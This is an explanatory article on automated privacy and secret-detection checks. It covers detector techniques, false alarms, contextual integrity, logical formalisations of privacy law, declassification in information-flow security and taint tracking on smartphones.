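# When disclosure is the job: how context decides what counts as sensitive output in automated privacy checks

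## What does an automated privacy check look at, and what counts as a false alarm?

An automated privacy check is software that inspects text, or an action a program is about to take, for sensitive content. It then lets the content through, masks part of it, blocks it or reports it. Companies run such checks, called data loss prevention (DLP), on outgoing email, shared files and web traffic. Software firms run them on source code to catch passwords that programmers pasted in by mistake. Now that chat assistants and AI agents answer customers and handle their records, developers also put checks between the language model and the people it writes to.

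The checks look for two sorts of content. Personal data, or PII ("personally identifiable information"), is information that identifies a person or belongs to one, such as a name, an address or an account number. A secret, in security, is a credential that grants access, such as a password, a token or an API key (the string one program presents to another to prove that it may connect). Using either usually means showing it to somebody. For example, a pharmacy's assistant has to tell a customer where the parcel is going, and a tool that issues a new access key has to display it. A check that treats every such string as a leak will stop these services from doing their job.

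### How detectors find sensitive strings

The detector is the part of a check that finds and labels sensitive-looking content. The simplest kind is a pattern, usually a regular expression, which describes the characters a string may contain and their order. According to GitGuardian, which sells secret scanners, Amazon's access keys start with "AKIA" followed by 16 more characters, so a one-line pattern can find them in any amount of code. Patterns work well when the issuer designed the string to stand out. Card numbers are harder to detect because they are just runs of digits. In *checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins (Luhn for credit cards, MOD-97 for IBANs)*, the developer ajv009 (2026) tried a card pattern that accepts any run of 13 to 20 digits. It matched book numbers, product barcodes, timestamps and the first digits of pi.

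A checksum removes many of these. The issuer computes the last digit of a card number from the others, and the Luhn test checks that the digits agree. Starting from the right, the test doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds everything up, and accepts the number if the total divides by ten. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number used to test payment systems, passes because the doubled digits add up to 22 and the remaining ones to 8, for a total of 30. Changing any single digit would make it fail. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, the company's DLP product flags only numbers of 14 to 19 digits that pass the test. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the same pairing of pattern and checksum for Presidio, an open-source detection toolkit.

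Some numbers that are not cards still pass the Luhn test. In ajv009's table, the pattern alone flagged all 20 numbers that were not cards, and adding the Luhn test cut that to seven. One of the seven was 20260322150000, the timestamp for three in the afternoon on 22 March 2026, whose Luhn total is also 30. About one random number in ten passes, because the total can end in any of ten digits and only one of them is accepted. Seven in 20 is well above that rate, but the 20 strings were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they cannot be used to estimate one. The software can also create a false match itself. Broadcom, which sells a DLP product, describes a case where the filter dropped the comma between two neighbouring spreadsheet cells. Each cell held a number with four digits on either side of the decimal point, so the pair became four groups of four digits, and some of these pairs passed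 the Luhn test.

Many credentials follow no published format and carry no checksum. Scanners look for these by measuring randomness, on the assumption that a machine-generated key looks more random than ordinary text or code. A common measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each distinct character takes up. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0 bits per character, and a string of sixteen different characters scores 4. This measure can miss a weak but real password such as "sunshine", which scores only 2.5, and it can flag strings that don't give access to anything, such as a file's hash or a sample key in a manual. Some scanners therefore also check the string's context. GitGuardian gives the examples of a string in a test file and a comment that calls it an example key.

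Names and street addresses have no fixed shape, so developers detect them with tagging models, which learn from labelled text to assign a category to each word or piece of a word. In the model card for its free detector Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) gives the example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", in which the model tags "Ben Morgan" as a private person and "12 3rd St." as a private address. Tagging models can also use neighbouring words to help classify a number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small detector for the technology company Cisco on 1.12 million examples, with a written rule for each category. Under their rule for cards, a number that the text presents as a card number gets a label even if it fails the Luhn test. Format alone is never enough, so "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" gets no label, although the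 digits pass the test.

The remaining type is a language model that receives the text and written instructions, then returns a verdict. The instructions can ask for more than a category. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), an evaluation of how AI agents handle private information, has three alternative questions about each item in a message: whether it discloses personal data about someone other than the user, whether the task could be completed without it, and whether the recipient has a legitimate reason to receive this fact about this person, given the task and the channel. A language model can judge whether the reason is legitimate only if somebody tells it who the recipient is. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among interacting agents, the judging model receives a single post and the author's profile, and marks which of ten areas of life (health, finance, housing and so on) the post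 reveals. The researchers left out the surrounding thread to keep the judge from drifting towards the habits of the agents under test. As a result, the judge is not told whom the author was answering.

### Where a check sits and what it does

A check can inspect the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's reply before the user sees it. It can also inspect a tool call, which is the model's instruction to other software (such as "send this email"), and the result that comes back. It can scan stored files, and developers can run it in automated tests to look for leaks in trial conversations before any customer is involved.

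Where a check runs determines which text it covers and what other information it can use. The filter in Amazon's Bedrock service covers prompts and replies but, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, skips the arguments and results of tool calls. If the model passes a customer's email address to a file-writing tool, for instance, the address goes through unmasked. A check on replies in a logged-in chat could, in principle, look up whose session it is, while a scanner of old transcripts may have only the text.

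Once the detector has flagged something, the mildest response is to report it. CodeRabbit, a code-review service, can run Presidio over changed files and list the findings in its review. Masking replaces the string with a placeholder such as {NAME}, or leaves only the last few characters visible. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, a component for agent developers, offers both. Blocking withholds the whole message and shows the user a prepared notice instead.

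The same false alarm does more harm as the check's response goes from reporting to masking to blocking. A report wastes a minute of a reviewer's time. Masking hides the address from the customer, and blocking withholds the entire answer. The last two are cases of over-withholding, which means refusing, masking or omitting information that the recipient should have received.

### Two kinds of false alarm

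Suppose a pharmacy that delivers prescriptions has an assistant that answers messages, and the assistant writes, "The delivery address is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." It might send this to the customer who lives there and wants to confirm the order, to the courier who has the parcel, or to a stranger who typed in the customer's name and asked. The first two disclosures are proper, and the third is a leak, meaning a disclosure that breaks the norms of its setting (the idea comes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy). A detector that receives only this sentence gets the same input in all three cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts.

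People use "false positive" for two different errors. In a recognition error, the detector misidentifies the string, such as an order number that looks like a card number or a timestamp that passes the Luhn test. In an appropriateness error, the detector identifies the string correctly but flags a proper disclosure, as when a pharmacy customer asks for the address and gets a row of asterisks. A better detector can fix recognition errors, but fixing appropriateness errors requires knowing who is telling whom, and why, which may not appear anywhere in the text.

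*CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the input side. A warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain asks a chatbot how to be less tired after long shifts, and also mentions a home town and two children. A generic redaction tool replaces all four details with placeholders before the question reaches the model. The labels are all correct, but the model needed to know about the job and the back pain, though not the town or the children, to give a useful answer.

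The opposite error is a missed leak. Some leaks are missed because the detector fails to recognise sensitive information, and detectors vary widely in how often this happens. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. On the most sensitive categories, such as religion, medical information and criminal offences, Presidio found 7% of the entries, against 74% for the language model GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number, Presidio found 2% and the two language models 78% and 84%. They caution that generated text may state things like religion more plainly than real records do, which would inflate the language models' scores. Other leaks are missed because of what the check is set to ignore. If the pharmacy exempts addresses from the check because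 of complaints, the stranger gets the address however well the detector works.

Engineers summarise these errors with three ratios. TP is the number of real problems the check flagged, FP is the number of harmless items it flagged, FN is the number of real problems it missed, and TN is the number of harmless items it left alone.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are real problems.
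- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real problems that the check flagged.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the check flagged.

All three depend on what one counts as a real problem, and people who build detectors count differently from people who run a pharmacy. Hsu and Berlin used 100,000 real chatbot conversations to set their detector's thresholds so that the false positive rate for each category stayed at or below 0.1%. They count a conversation as a false positive when the detector flags a category that appears nowhere in the text. If an assistant reads a customer's own phone number back and the detector flags it, they count that as a correct detection. The 0.1% therefore covers only recognition errors, and an operator can't use it to estimate how many proper replies a check built on this detector would interrupt.

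This is a sensible way to measure a component. Hsu and Berlin leave each application to decide which identifiers matter, and OpenAI leaves the surrounding system to decide whether to mask or remove the flagged text or raise an alert. This becomes a problem when the surrounding system simply blocks whatever the detector flags, because then nobody has decided which identifiers matter or what should happen to each.

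### The pharmacy in numbers

Suppose the assistant sends 100,000 replies. Of these, 20,000 properly contain the customer's own address, 200 leak someone else's, and 79,800 contain no address. These figures are invented, but a delivery service that confirms addresses all day and rarely mixes up two customers would produce something like them. Suppose also that the pharmacy has a perfect address recogniser, which finds every address and never mistakes anything else for one.

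It flags 20,200 replies. By the detector builder's count, its precision and recall are both 100% and its false positive rate is zero. By the pharmacy's count, only 200 of the flags are leaks:

precision = 200 / 20,200 ≈ 1%

Recall is still 100%, and the false positive rate is 20,000 / 99,800, or about 20%. If the check reports the replies it flags, a reviewer reads about a hundred harmless replies for each leak. If it blocks them, 20,000 customers don't get an address they were entitled to.

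The recogniser is already perfect, so better recognition cannot raise the 1% precision, and worse recognition does not help either. If it finds only a share r of addresses, whoever they belong to, it flags 20,200r replies, of which 200r are leaks, and precision stays at 1%. If it also flags e strings that are not addresses, precision falls to 200r / (20,200r + e). Raising the detector's threshold therefore reduces the number of flagged leaks and flagged proper replies in the same proportion. Within the text, only a clue to whose address it is, such as "your neighbour's parcel", can raise precision, and a detector that uses such a clue is doing more than recognising addresses.

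The figures resemble a well-known problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to real attacks. Even a detector that catches every attack is nearly useless if it also flags one harmless record in a thousand, because only about 2% of its alarms are then real, and Axelsson thought people would stop caring about them. If the false positive rate drops to one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms are real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could become that accurate, but a more accurate one would at least help. In the pharmacy, a better recogniser would not reduce the 20,000 false alarms, because they are all correct recognitions.

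Information about the recipient helps. The check could compare each address with the logged-in customer's record and flag only those that differ. Suppose this comparison is rather sloppy, wrongly flagging 1% of customers' own addresses, perhaps because someone has just moved or the record spells the street differently, and missing 1% of the leaks.

| Replies | Number | Flags from a perfect address recogniser | Flags after a sloppy comparison with the recipient's record |
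| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No address | 79,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer's own address | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Someone else's address | 200 | 200 | 198 |
| Total flags | | 20,200 | 398 |
| Precision | | 1% | 50% |
| Recall | | 100% | 99% |

The comparison makes the check miss two leaks, but precision rises about fiftyfold and 19,800 more customers get their answer. It relies on the login, so a stranger with a stolen password would pass. It also fails for the courier. The address on the parcel is not the courier's own, so the check would flag every delivery instruction, and a rule that exempted couriers would give any of them any customer's address at any time. To get this case right, the check needs information showing that this courier is carrying this parcel and has not yet delivered it.

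## What makes the same disclosure proper in one setting and a leak in another?

A pharmacy's courier should have access to the delivery address while the parcel is in the van, but not a month later. According to the theory of contextual integrity, privacy is intact when information flows as the norms of the setting allow. In an information flow, a sender passes a type of information about a subject to a recipient under some condition.

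### What privacy is not

Nissenbaum (2013), the information scientist who devised the theory, wrote on a lecture slide that respecting privacy does not mean giving people control over data about them, stopping the flow of information, or banning all flows inside a private zone while allowing any outside it.

Contextual integrity began as a challenge to the line between private and public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) set out to explain what is wrong with watching people in public, for instance with street cameras or shops' loyalty cards. *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009), a set of course slides on the article, lists the three principles that guided American law: limiting intrusion by government agents, restricting access to sensitive information, and protecting private places. A company that films a public street breaks none of them. Nissenbaum answered that streets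 have norms about information too. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains that a camera prevents passers-by from seeing who is looking at them, as they normally could.

Secrecy fails as a definition of privacy for a different reason. If privacy meant that information was never shared, every useful disclosure would reduce it, and people would constantly have to trade it against convenience or public health. Tenants show landlords their finances and taxpayers report their earnings, but in Nissenbaum's view neither group gives up any privacy, because these flows of information are appropriate. A filter that flags every address it recognises applies the secrecy definition, whether or not its developer accepts it.

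Passages that Internet2 collected from Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context* describe the right to privacy as a right to the appropriate flow of personal information, not a right to control it or restrict access to it. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, a section of a textbook on social research, illustrates this with a health record. Many patients don't mind if their doctor passes the record to another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold it to a marketing company. In this theory, consent is one possible condition on a flow, but some appropriate flows don't need it. American doctors have to report certain diseases whether or not the patient agrees, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, use this to show that a norm can serve public health against an individual's wishes.

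### The five parameters

The 2004 article had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness, as Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains, settle which personal information fits a setting. Norms of distribution govern how it may travel, and Radics lists confidentiality, need, entitlement and obligation among their grounds. In later work Nissenbaum used a single template with five parameters:

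- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass

The template describes subject, sender and recipient by their roles, such as patient or pharmacist, because norms apply to roles rather than to named individuals. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that the analysis is inconclusive unless all five parameters have a value.

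In the pharmacy from the previous section, the assistant (sender) gives the courier (recipient) a customer's (subject) delivery address (information type) so that the courier can deliver the parcel now in the van (transmission principle). This flow is proper, and the table changes one of its five parameters at a time. The verdicts are my guess at what most pharmacy customers would say, and a particular pharmacy could have different norms.

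| Parameter changed | New value | Verdict | What changes in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | A neighbour who offers to take the parcel round | Leak | Nothing |
| Sender | A clerk at the customer's dental practice | Leak | Nothing |
| Transmission principle | The courier delivered the parcel last month and is curious | Leak | Nothing |
| Subject | Another customer, whose record the assistant opened by mistake | Leak | A different address |
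| Information type | The medicine in the parcel | Leak | A medicine instead of an address |

A text-only detector therefore can't detect a change of recipient, sender or transmission principle. When the subject changes, it finds a different address and gives it the same label. The label changes only when the message discloses the medicine instead of the address. The surrounding software often has data on the sender and the recipient. The transmission principle can be harder to find, since the delivery status may be in a dispatch system that the chat software never queries.

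### Judging a norm by the aims of its setting

Sometimes a new practice breaks an existing norm and is still an improvement, so the theory also needs a way to judge norms. Nissenbaum judges them by the purpose of the setting. Health care exists to relieve pain, prevent contagion and cure disease, and a norm about health information is legitimate if it serves such aims. Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that earlier work had put too little emphasis on this part of the theory, even though aims and values define a setting.

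Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe how an analyst compares an old information flow with a new one at three levels. The analyst works out who gains and who loses, then how the new flow affects general values such as fairness and the rule of law, and finally how it affects the aims of the setting.

Suppose pharmacy staff used to give delivery details only to the customer, but the pharmacy now wants its assistant to give them to any relative who has the order number. Housebound customers would benefit, because a daughter could make sure somebody is there to take the delivery. But a customer who is hiding a medicine from a violent partner could be seriously harmed. People who fear this may stop ordering, which defeats the purpose of a pharmacy. A norm that lets the assistant tell only relatives the customer has named would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

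### Norms as logical formulas

Software needs norms stated more precisely than this. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, by Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum (2006), expresses part of the theory in temporal logic, which can represent what happened earlier and what must happen later. In its model, agents hold roles and send each other messages about a subject. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, describes the resulting history of who did what and who knew what at each point as a trace. A policy divides the possible traces into those that respect privacy and those that violate it.

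A positive norm allows a flow if some condition holds. A negative norm allows a flow only if some condition holds. To be allowed overall, a flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

allowed = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and N₁ and N₂ and …

A flow that violates even one negative norm is not allowed, however many positive norms permit it. A negative norm has the form "if the flow is of this kind, then this condition must hold", so flows of other kinds satisfy it automatically.

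DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, extended this logic and translated the disclosure rules of two American laws, HIPAA for health records and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) for financial ones. One HIPAA clause permits a "covered entity", such as a hospital, to disclose protected health information for the treatment activities of a health care provider. The translation goes phrase by phrase:

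1. The word "may" makes the clause a positive norm, so the translation is a list of conditions that together give permission.
2. "A covered entity" becomes activerole(p₁, covered-entity). The sender, p₁, is currently acting as a covered entity.
3. "A health care provider" becomes activerole(p₂, provider(q)). The recipient, p₂, is currently acting as a provider for q, the subject. The clause doesn't mention the subject here, so this step already involves some interpretation.
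4. "Protected health information" becomes t ∈ phi. The information type, t, belongs to that category.
5. "For treatment activities" becomes u ∈ treatment(p₂). The purpose of the message, u, is treatment by that provider.

Joining the four conditions with "and" gives the norm:

activerole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ activerole(p₂, provider(q)) ∧ (t ∈ phi) ∧ (u ∈ treatment(p₂))

Suppose a pharmacy covered by HIPAA sends a customer's list of medicines to the surgeon who will operate tomorrow. All four conditions hold. If the recipient is only a curious neighbour, the second condition fails and this norm does not permit the disclosure. Psychotherapy notes also count as protected health information, so this norm on its own would let a hospital send them to the surgeon. A negative norm prevents this by requiring the patient's authorisation, with a few exceptions, such as when the therapist who wrote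 the notes uses them for treatment.

HIPAA and GLBA differ in how they handle disclosures that no clause covers. DeYoung and colleagues counted 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions in the HIPAA rules, so HIPAA forbids whatever no clause permits. GLBA has 5 negative norms, 10 exceptions and no explicit positive norms, so it allows whatever no clause forbids. Anyone who writes norms for a privacy check also has to decide whether to allow or forbid flows that nobody anticipated.

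Conditions on the past use operators such as "since". The courier's permission would be:

(not delivered) since (assigned to this courier)

The condition is true if the pharmacy assigned the parcel to the courier earlier and nobody has delivered it since. Similarly, under a GLBA clause, a bank may give a customer's data to an unaffiliated company only if it told the customer long enough beforehand and the customer has not opted out since. Other conditions concern the future. A hospital may list an unconscious patient in its directory without first offering the chance to refuse, but it must offer that chance once this becomes practicable.

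Future conditions make compliance harder to define because nobody has met them at the moment of disclosure. Barth and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards. An action is weakly compliant if it meets the policy's present requirements, and strongly compliant if it is also still possible to meet the obligations that follow. For example, a pharmacy might give a substitute courier a customer's address on condition that the pharmacy notifies the customer within a day. If the pharmacy cannot contact the customer, the disclosure can be weakly compliant but not strongly compliant.

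A computer can't evaluate all of these formulas by itself. Nearly every clause in DeYoung and colleagues' translation depends on whether a message contains a certain type of information about a certain subject, and they left this to people because classifying free text was too complex. Detectors now do this classification. Nearly all the HIPAA clauses also depend on purposes or beliefs. For example, one lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, but databases have no field for recording that suspicion. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that software could enforce 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 8 of the 15 GLBA clauses with no human effort per disclosure. With a little work by trained non-experts, it could enforce 47 and 12.

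For the rest, they proposed to let the flow through and audit it afterwards, because waiting for a reviewer before opening a hospital record delays care. Datta and colleagues developed an audit algorithm that marks each condition as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and passes the rest to human auditors. Sometimes good design makes a condition true in advance. If a hospital's information desk has access only to the directory and answers only directory requests, nobody has to check the purpose of each answer.

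The approach also works for the company filters described earlier. Shvartzshnaider, Pavlinovic and Wies (2017) designed VACCINE, a data loss prevention system that checks information flows against norms, and tried it with the American law on student records and the privacy regulations of the energy company Enron. In emulated company settings it improved on existing designs, and they judged it practical for companies with tens of thousands of people.

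### What surveys find about "sensitive" data

If the theory is right, people's opinion of a disclosure should change with the recipient and purpose, even when the type of information stays the same. Earlier surveys often asked how sensitive people found a type of information, such as health data, without saying who would receive it. Respondents may have imagined a recipient and purpose, and rated those as well.

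Martin and Nissenbaum tested this in 2016 by asking respondents to rate vignettes, or short descriptions of a situation. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, each vignette stated the type of information, who collected it and for what purpose. Martin and Nissenbaum deliberately left out the other parameters to keep the questions readable, and acknowledged that a full test would need all five. They concluded that ratings of "sensitive" data had partly measured two unstated confounding variables, the recipient and the purpose. Martin also led a larger survey on mobile apps, which ran four times between May 2013 and February 2014. Its 1,915 respondents rated 77,480 vignettes, about 40 each, and the results again supported the theory.

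Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) varied more of the parameters in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*. They combined eight household devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and twelve conditions, plus a version with no condition. After they dropped combinations that made no sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate, 3,840 information flows remained. The information was always about the device's owner. On a crowdsourcing site, 1,731 American adults rated how acceptable the flows were. The survey cost $2,800 and took under six hours.

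On average, respondents found data flows to anyone outside the home unacceptable unless the owner had consented. They gave especially low ratings to flows to internet providers, for advertising or into indefinite storage, whatever the device, and social media accounts were among the least acceptable recipients. The type of information also mattered. Respondents found a fitness tracker that sends exercise data considerably more acceptable than one that sends audio recordings. A detector that uses only the information type therefore has some relevant information, but people can rate the same type quite differently depending on who receives it and why.

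These surveys measure what paid respondents think of hypothetical disclosures. The responses are good evidence that a list of sensitive types leaves something out, but weaker evidence of the norm in any one pharmacy or hospital.

### Objections

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a legal critique, mentions a review of scientists who discuss the theory. The review found that their understanding of it varied and that none disagreed with it. Many of the theory's known difficulties come from Nissenbaum and from people who use it.

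One objection is that existing norms may be unjust or out of date. A theory that starts from custom seems to favour whatever is customary, a worry Nissenbaum raised in the 2004 article. The reply, in Radics's summary, is to compare the current norm with the proposed one on values such as preventing harm, equality, freedom and democracy, so an old norm can be rejected if the new one does better. I think this answers the objection, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Nissenbaum admits that people disagree about the aims of health care, such as whether prevention matters more than cure. People who disagree about the aims may never agree on the norm, and a privacy check can't resolve that for them.

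New settings may have no norms at all. Apthorpe and colleagues give the example of toasters that start sending data to the cloud. Nissenbaum's method is to judge the new flow by the aims of the setting it enters, and this often gives a usable answer. A pharmacy's chat assistant is new, but it does much of what a clerk at the counter did, so the clerk's norms are a reasonable place to start. The method works less well for raw data such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates. Nissenbaum concedes that the theory's norms don't cover such data at all, because it doesn't yet mean anything in any setting. Norms also change after somebody has programmed them into a system. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a description of a research project, gives the example of a classroom discussion board that enforces educational norms while online courses are changing education. It describes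 how the board should adapt as an unsolved problem.

Settings also overlap. People work from home and send personal messages from work, so a place or a device doesn't reveal which norms apply. In the logical version, DeYoung and colleagues deal with part of this by distinguishing the roles a person holds from the role in which the person is acting now. Somebody can be a bank's customer for years and spend most of that time acting as a parent, a professor or a patient. The distinction helps only if one can tell which role is active. If a pharmacist asks the assistant whether a customer's parcel has arrived, and the customer is the pharmacist's brother, the question could come from either role or both, but the login shows only "pharmacist". Datta and colleagues left the combination of different policies to future research.

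The last complaint is about how AI researchers use the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply it to language models and checked them against four of the theory's basic claims. Seven of the nine specify all five parameters. Only one treats privacy as appropriate flow, while the others measure something else, such as leakage of private data or compliance with a statute. All nine use a stand-in for norms, such as a law or people's stated preferences, and none mentions the comparison with the aims of the setting. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) makes a similar point about human-computer interaction research, which mostly identifies appropriate flows and rarely uses the whole framework to evaluate them.

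Using laws or surveys as stand-ins for privacy norms can give wrong answers. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, and patients in a poll might reject the duty to report diseases. The criticism also applies to the smart-home survey that Shvartzshnaider co-wrote, which presents average ratings as norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu now regard such surveys as a starting point for finding norms.

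They accept that parts of the framework are useful on their own, as long as researchers don't claim to have measured privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. I think this applies to most privacy checks. A check that compares all five parameters with the pharmacy's written norms can block disclosure to the stranger and allow it to the courier, even if nobody has examined whether those norms are good. But it would enforce a bad norm just as reliably, so somebody has to examine the norms before they go into the check.

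## How has security research handled programs whose job is to release secrets?

Computer security has a strict definition of a program that leaks nothing, and many useful programs fail it. Researchers call the definition noninterference: changing the secret inputs must not change what an outsider sees. Let s(m) be the visible output when the secret is m and the public inputs stay fixed. The requirement is:

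for all secrets m and n: s(m) = s(n)

Somebody who watches such a program learns nothing about the secret, because every other secret would have produced the same output.

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, a survey of research on deliberate release, give three examples of ordinary programs that noninterference rejects: a password checker, an average-salary query and a paid download. In pseudocode, they might look like this:

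```
login:     show (guess == password)
average:   show (salary1 + salary2 + salary3) / 3
download:  if paid then show file else show "Please pay first"
```

Suppose a visitor types "tulip" at the login. The program shows "true" if the password is "tulip" and "false" if it is "daisy". Only the secret differs, so the output depends on it. Even a failed login reveals that the password isn't "tulip". In the second program, raising one salary by 3,000 raises the average by 1,000. In the third, what a customer who has paid sees depends on the file. Only customers who haven't paid see the same message whatever the file contains.

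All three programs work as intended. The pharmacy's assistant also fails the noninterference test, because changing the address in the record changes the reply. The test correctly detects that information has passed to somebody, but it cannot represent that the person should have it.

### What, who, where and when

Declassification is the deliberate, permitted release of secret information by a program. Sabelfeld and Sands use four questions to classify the many definitions of safe declassification.

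**What** may the program release? A policy can name a permitted part or summary of the secret, f(m), and forbid everything else:

if f(m) = f(n), then s(m) = s(n)

For the salary query, f is the average, so two payrolls with the same average must produce the same output. If a receipt shows the last four digits of a card, two cards that share those digits must produce identical receipts. If f returns the same value for every secret, the rule becomes noninterference.

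Some approaches restrict **who** controls the release. One labels each piece of data with an owner and lets only the owner release it. Another, robust declassification, requires that an attacker who interferes with the program learn no more than one who only watches it.

A policy can restrict **where** a program releases secrets, allowing release only through a designated component or at marked lines of code. Programmers then know which part to inspect.

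Some definitions restrict **when** a program may release a secret. For example, a shop may release a software key after it receives confirmation of payment. Other definitions allow a leak if exploiting it would take an attacker impractically long, or if it has only a tiny probability of happening.

These questions overlap only partly with the five parameters of contextual integrity. "Who" refers to the person who controls the release, and the recipient usually appears only as a security level, such as "public". Sabelfeld and Sands considered "why" but left it out. They agree that the reason for a release matters, but they think it is specific to each application and belongs to the design stage, before anybody writes code.

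### How a permitted release can let out too much

Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record at most four digits of a card number per purchase but doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them can choose a different four each time and learn all 16 after four purchases without breaking the policy.

The password checker has a similar weakness. Someone with unlimited attempts at a four-digit PIN will find it within 10,000 guesses. Under a policy that covers only what a program may release, permission to test any guess is therefore equivalent to permission to read the PIN, because both can eventually reveal all of it. The difference is speed, so the policy also needs to limit attempts.

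Websites often store a hash of a password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Suppose a policy permits a program to publish the hash. If no other password has the same hash, the hash identifies the password in principle, even though nobody can work it out in practice. One well-known definition, called delimited release, ignores how hard the hash is to reverse, so it allows the program to publish the hash and then the password itself.

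Some pieces of information are safe to release alone but not together. If a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, neither the encrypted message nor the pad reveals anything about the content by itself, but anyone who has both can read the message. A policy can permit the release of either one but not both, and software that enforces it has to track what it has already released.

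To catch such problems, Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles for testing a definition of safe release:

- *Semantic consistency*: replacing code that releases nothing with equivalent code does not change the verdict.
- *Conservativity*: a program with no permitted releases is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference.
- *Monotonicity of release*: adding a permission to a secure program cannot make it insecure.
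- *Non-occlusion*: a permitted release cannot hide another leak.

They illustrate the last principle with a deliberately naive rule that compares pairs of runs and accepts any difference in the output if one of the runs performs a permitted release. This rule satisfies the first three principles, but it would accept a program that checks a password, which is allowed, and then prints somebody's medical record. A privacy check that skips every reply containing the customer's own address has the same fault, since it would pass a reply that also contains a neighbour's address.

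When a definition fails one of the four principles, Sabelfeld and Sands treat the failure as a sign of a possible weakness that needs explaining. They don't require every definition to satisfy all four.

### Following private data through a phone

All these definitions assume that somebody has written down what the program may release. When smartphones became popular, people installed apps from thousands of developers, usually with no such policy and no access to the code. Researchers first tried to find out which private data the apps sent.

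Their main method was taint tracking. The tracking software marks data from a sensitive source, copies the mark to anything the program computes from that data, and looks for marks when data leaves the device. In a weather app, this might work as follows:

```
place   := read GPS                  marked "location"
request := "forecast for " + place   marked "location"
send request to server               report: location has left the phone
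```

The mark doesn't depend on what the data looks like, so it can remain attached after a change of format that would stop a pattern from matching. Researchers now use similar labels to control what AI agents do with data.

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) built taint tracking into Android in *TaintDroid*. It marks data from sources such as the GPS receiver, camera, microphone and address book, and records which app sends that data and where. To keep the phone fast, they stored one combined mark for each file and each message between apps, so a single private item marks the whole file or message. This approach failed badly for the IMSI, a number that identifies a mobile subscriber. The IMSI contains country and network codes that Android also uses as settings, so the marks spread to unrelated data, and they stopped tracking the IMSI for their study.

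TaintDroid can also miss leaks. Suppose an app runs "if digit is 7, set copy to 7" and does the same for the other nine digits. The variable "copy" then holds the secret digit but has no mark, because the app never copied the digit directly. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, and a malicious developer can use it to avoid detection.

In May 2010, Enck and colleagues tested 30 apps chosen at random from 358 popular ones that could use the internet and had access to location, camera or audio data. They used the apps for slightly over 100 minutes in total. The apps opened 1,130 network connections, and TaintDroid flagged 105 of them. The researchers judged each flagged connection by evidence such as the server's name, readable text in the message and what the app had just done.

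They found 37 of the 105 clearly legitimate. These came from Google's map software, which has to send a location to download the right map. The remaining 68 were potential misuse. Half of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers without asking for consent, and seven sent the phone's identification number to their own servers without mentioning it in a licence agreement.

Enck and colleagues reported no false positives, because all 105 connections that TaintDroid flagged carried private data. TaintDroid therefore made no recognition errors in this test, but it made at least 37 appropriateness errors by flagging legitimate disclosures. Its precision for improper disclosures was at most 68/105, or 65%.

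### Looking for signs of intention

Later researchers tried to separate the map downloads from the misuse. Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *AppIntent* (2013), defined a leak as a transmission that the user did not intend. They thought it almost impossible for software to determine intention automatically, so AppIntent prepares evidence for a human analyst:

1. It analyses the app's code, without running it, to find paths along which private data could leave the phone.
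2. It works out which taps and other inputs would send the app down each path. The technique, symbolic execution, treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that meet the conditions along the way. Taps can come in endless orders, so AppIntent considers only events that could contribute to the transmission.
3. It replays these steps on a phone and highlights the buttons a user would press, while the analyst watches.

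For a messaging app, the replay showed a user selecting a message, tapping "forward", entering a recipient and tapping "send". For Tapsnake, a malicious snake game, it showed the app waiting 15 minutes and then sending the user's location to a third party, which has nothing to do with playing the game.

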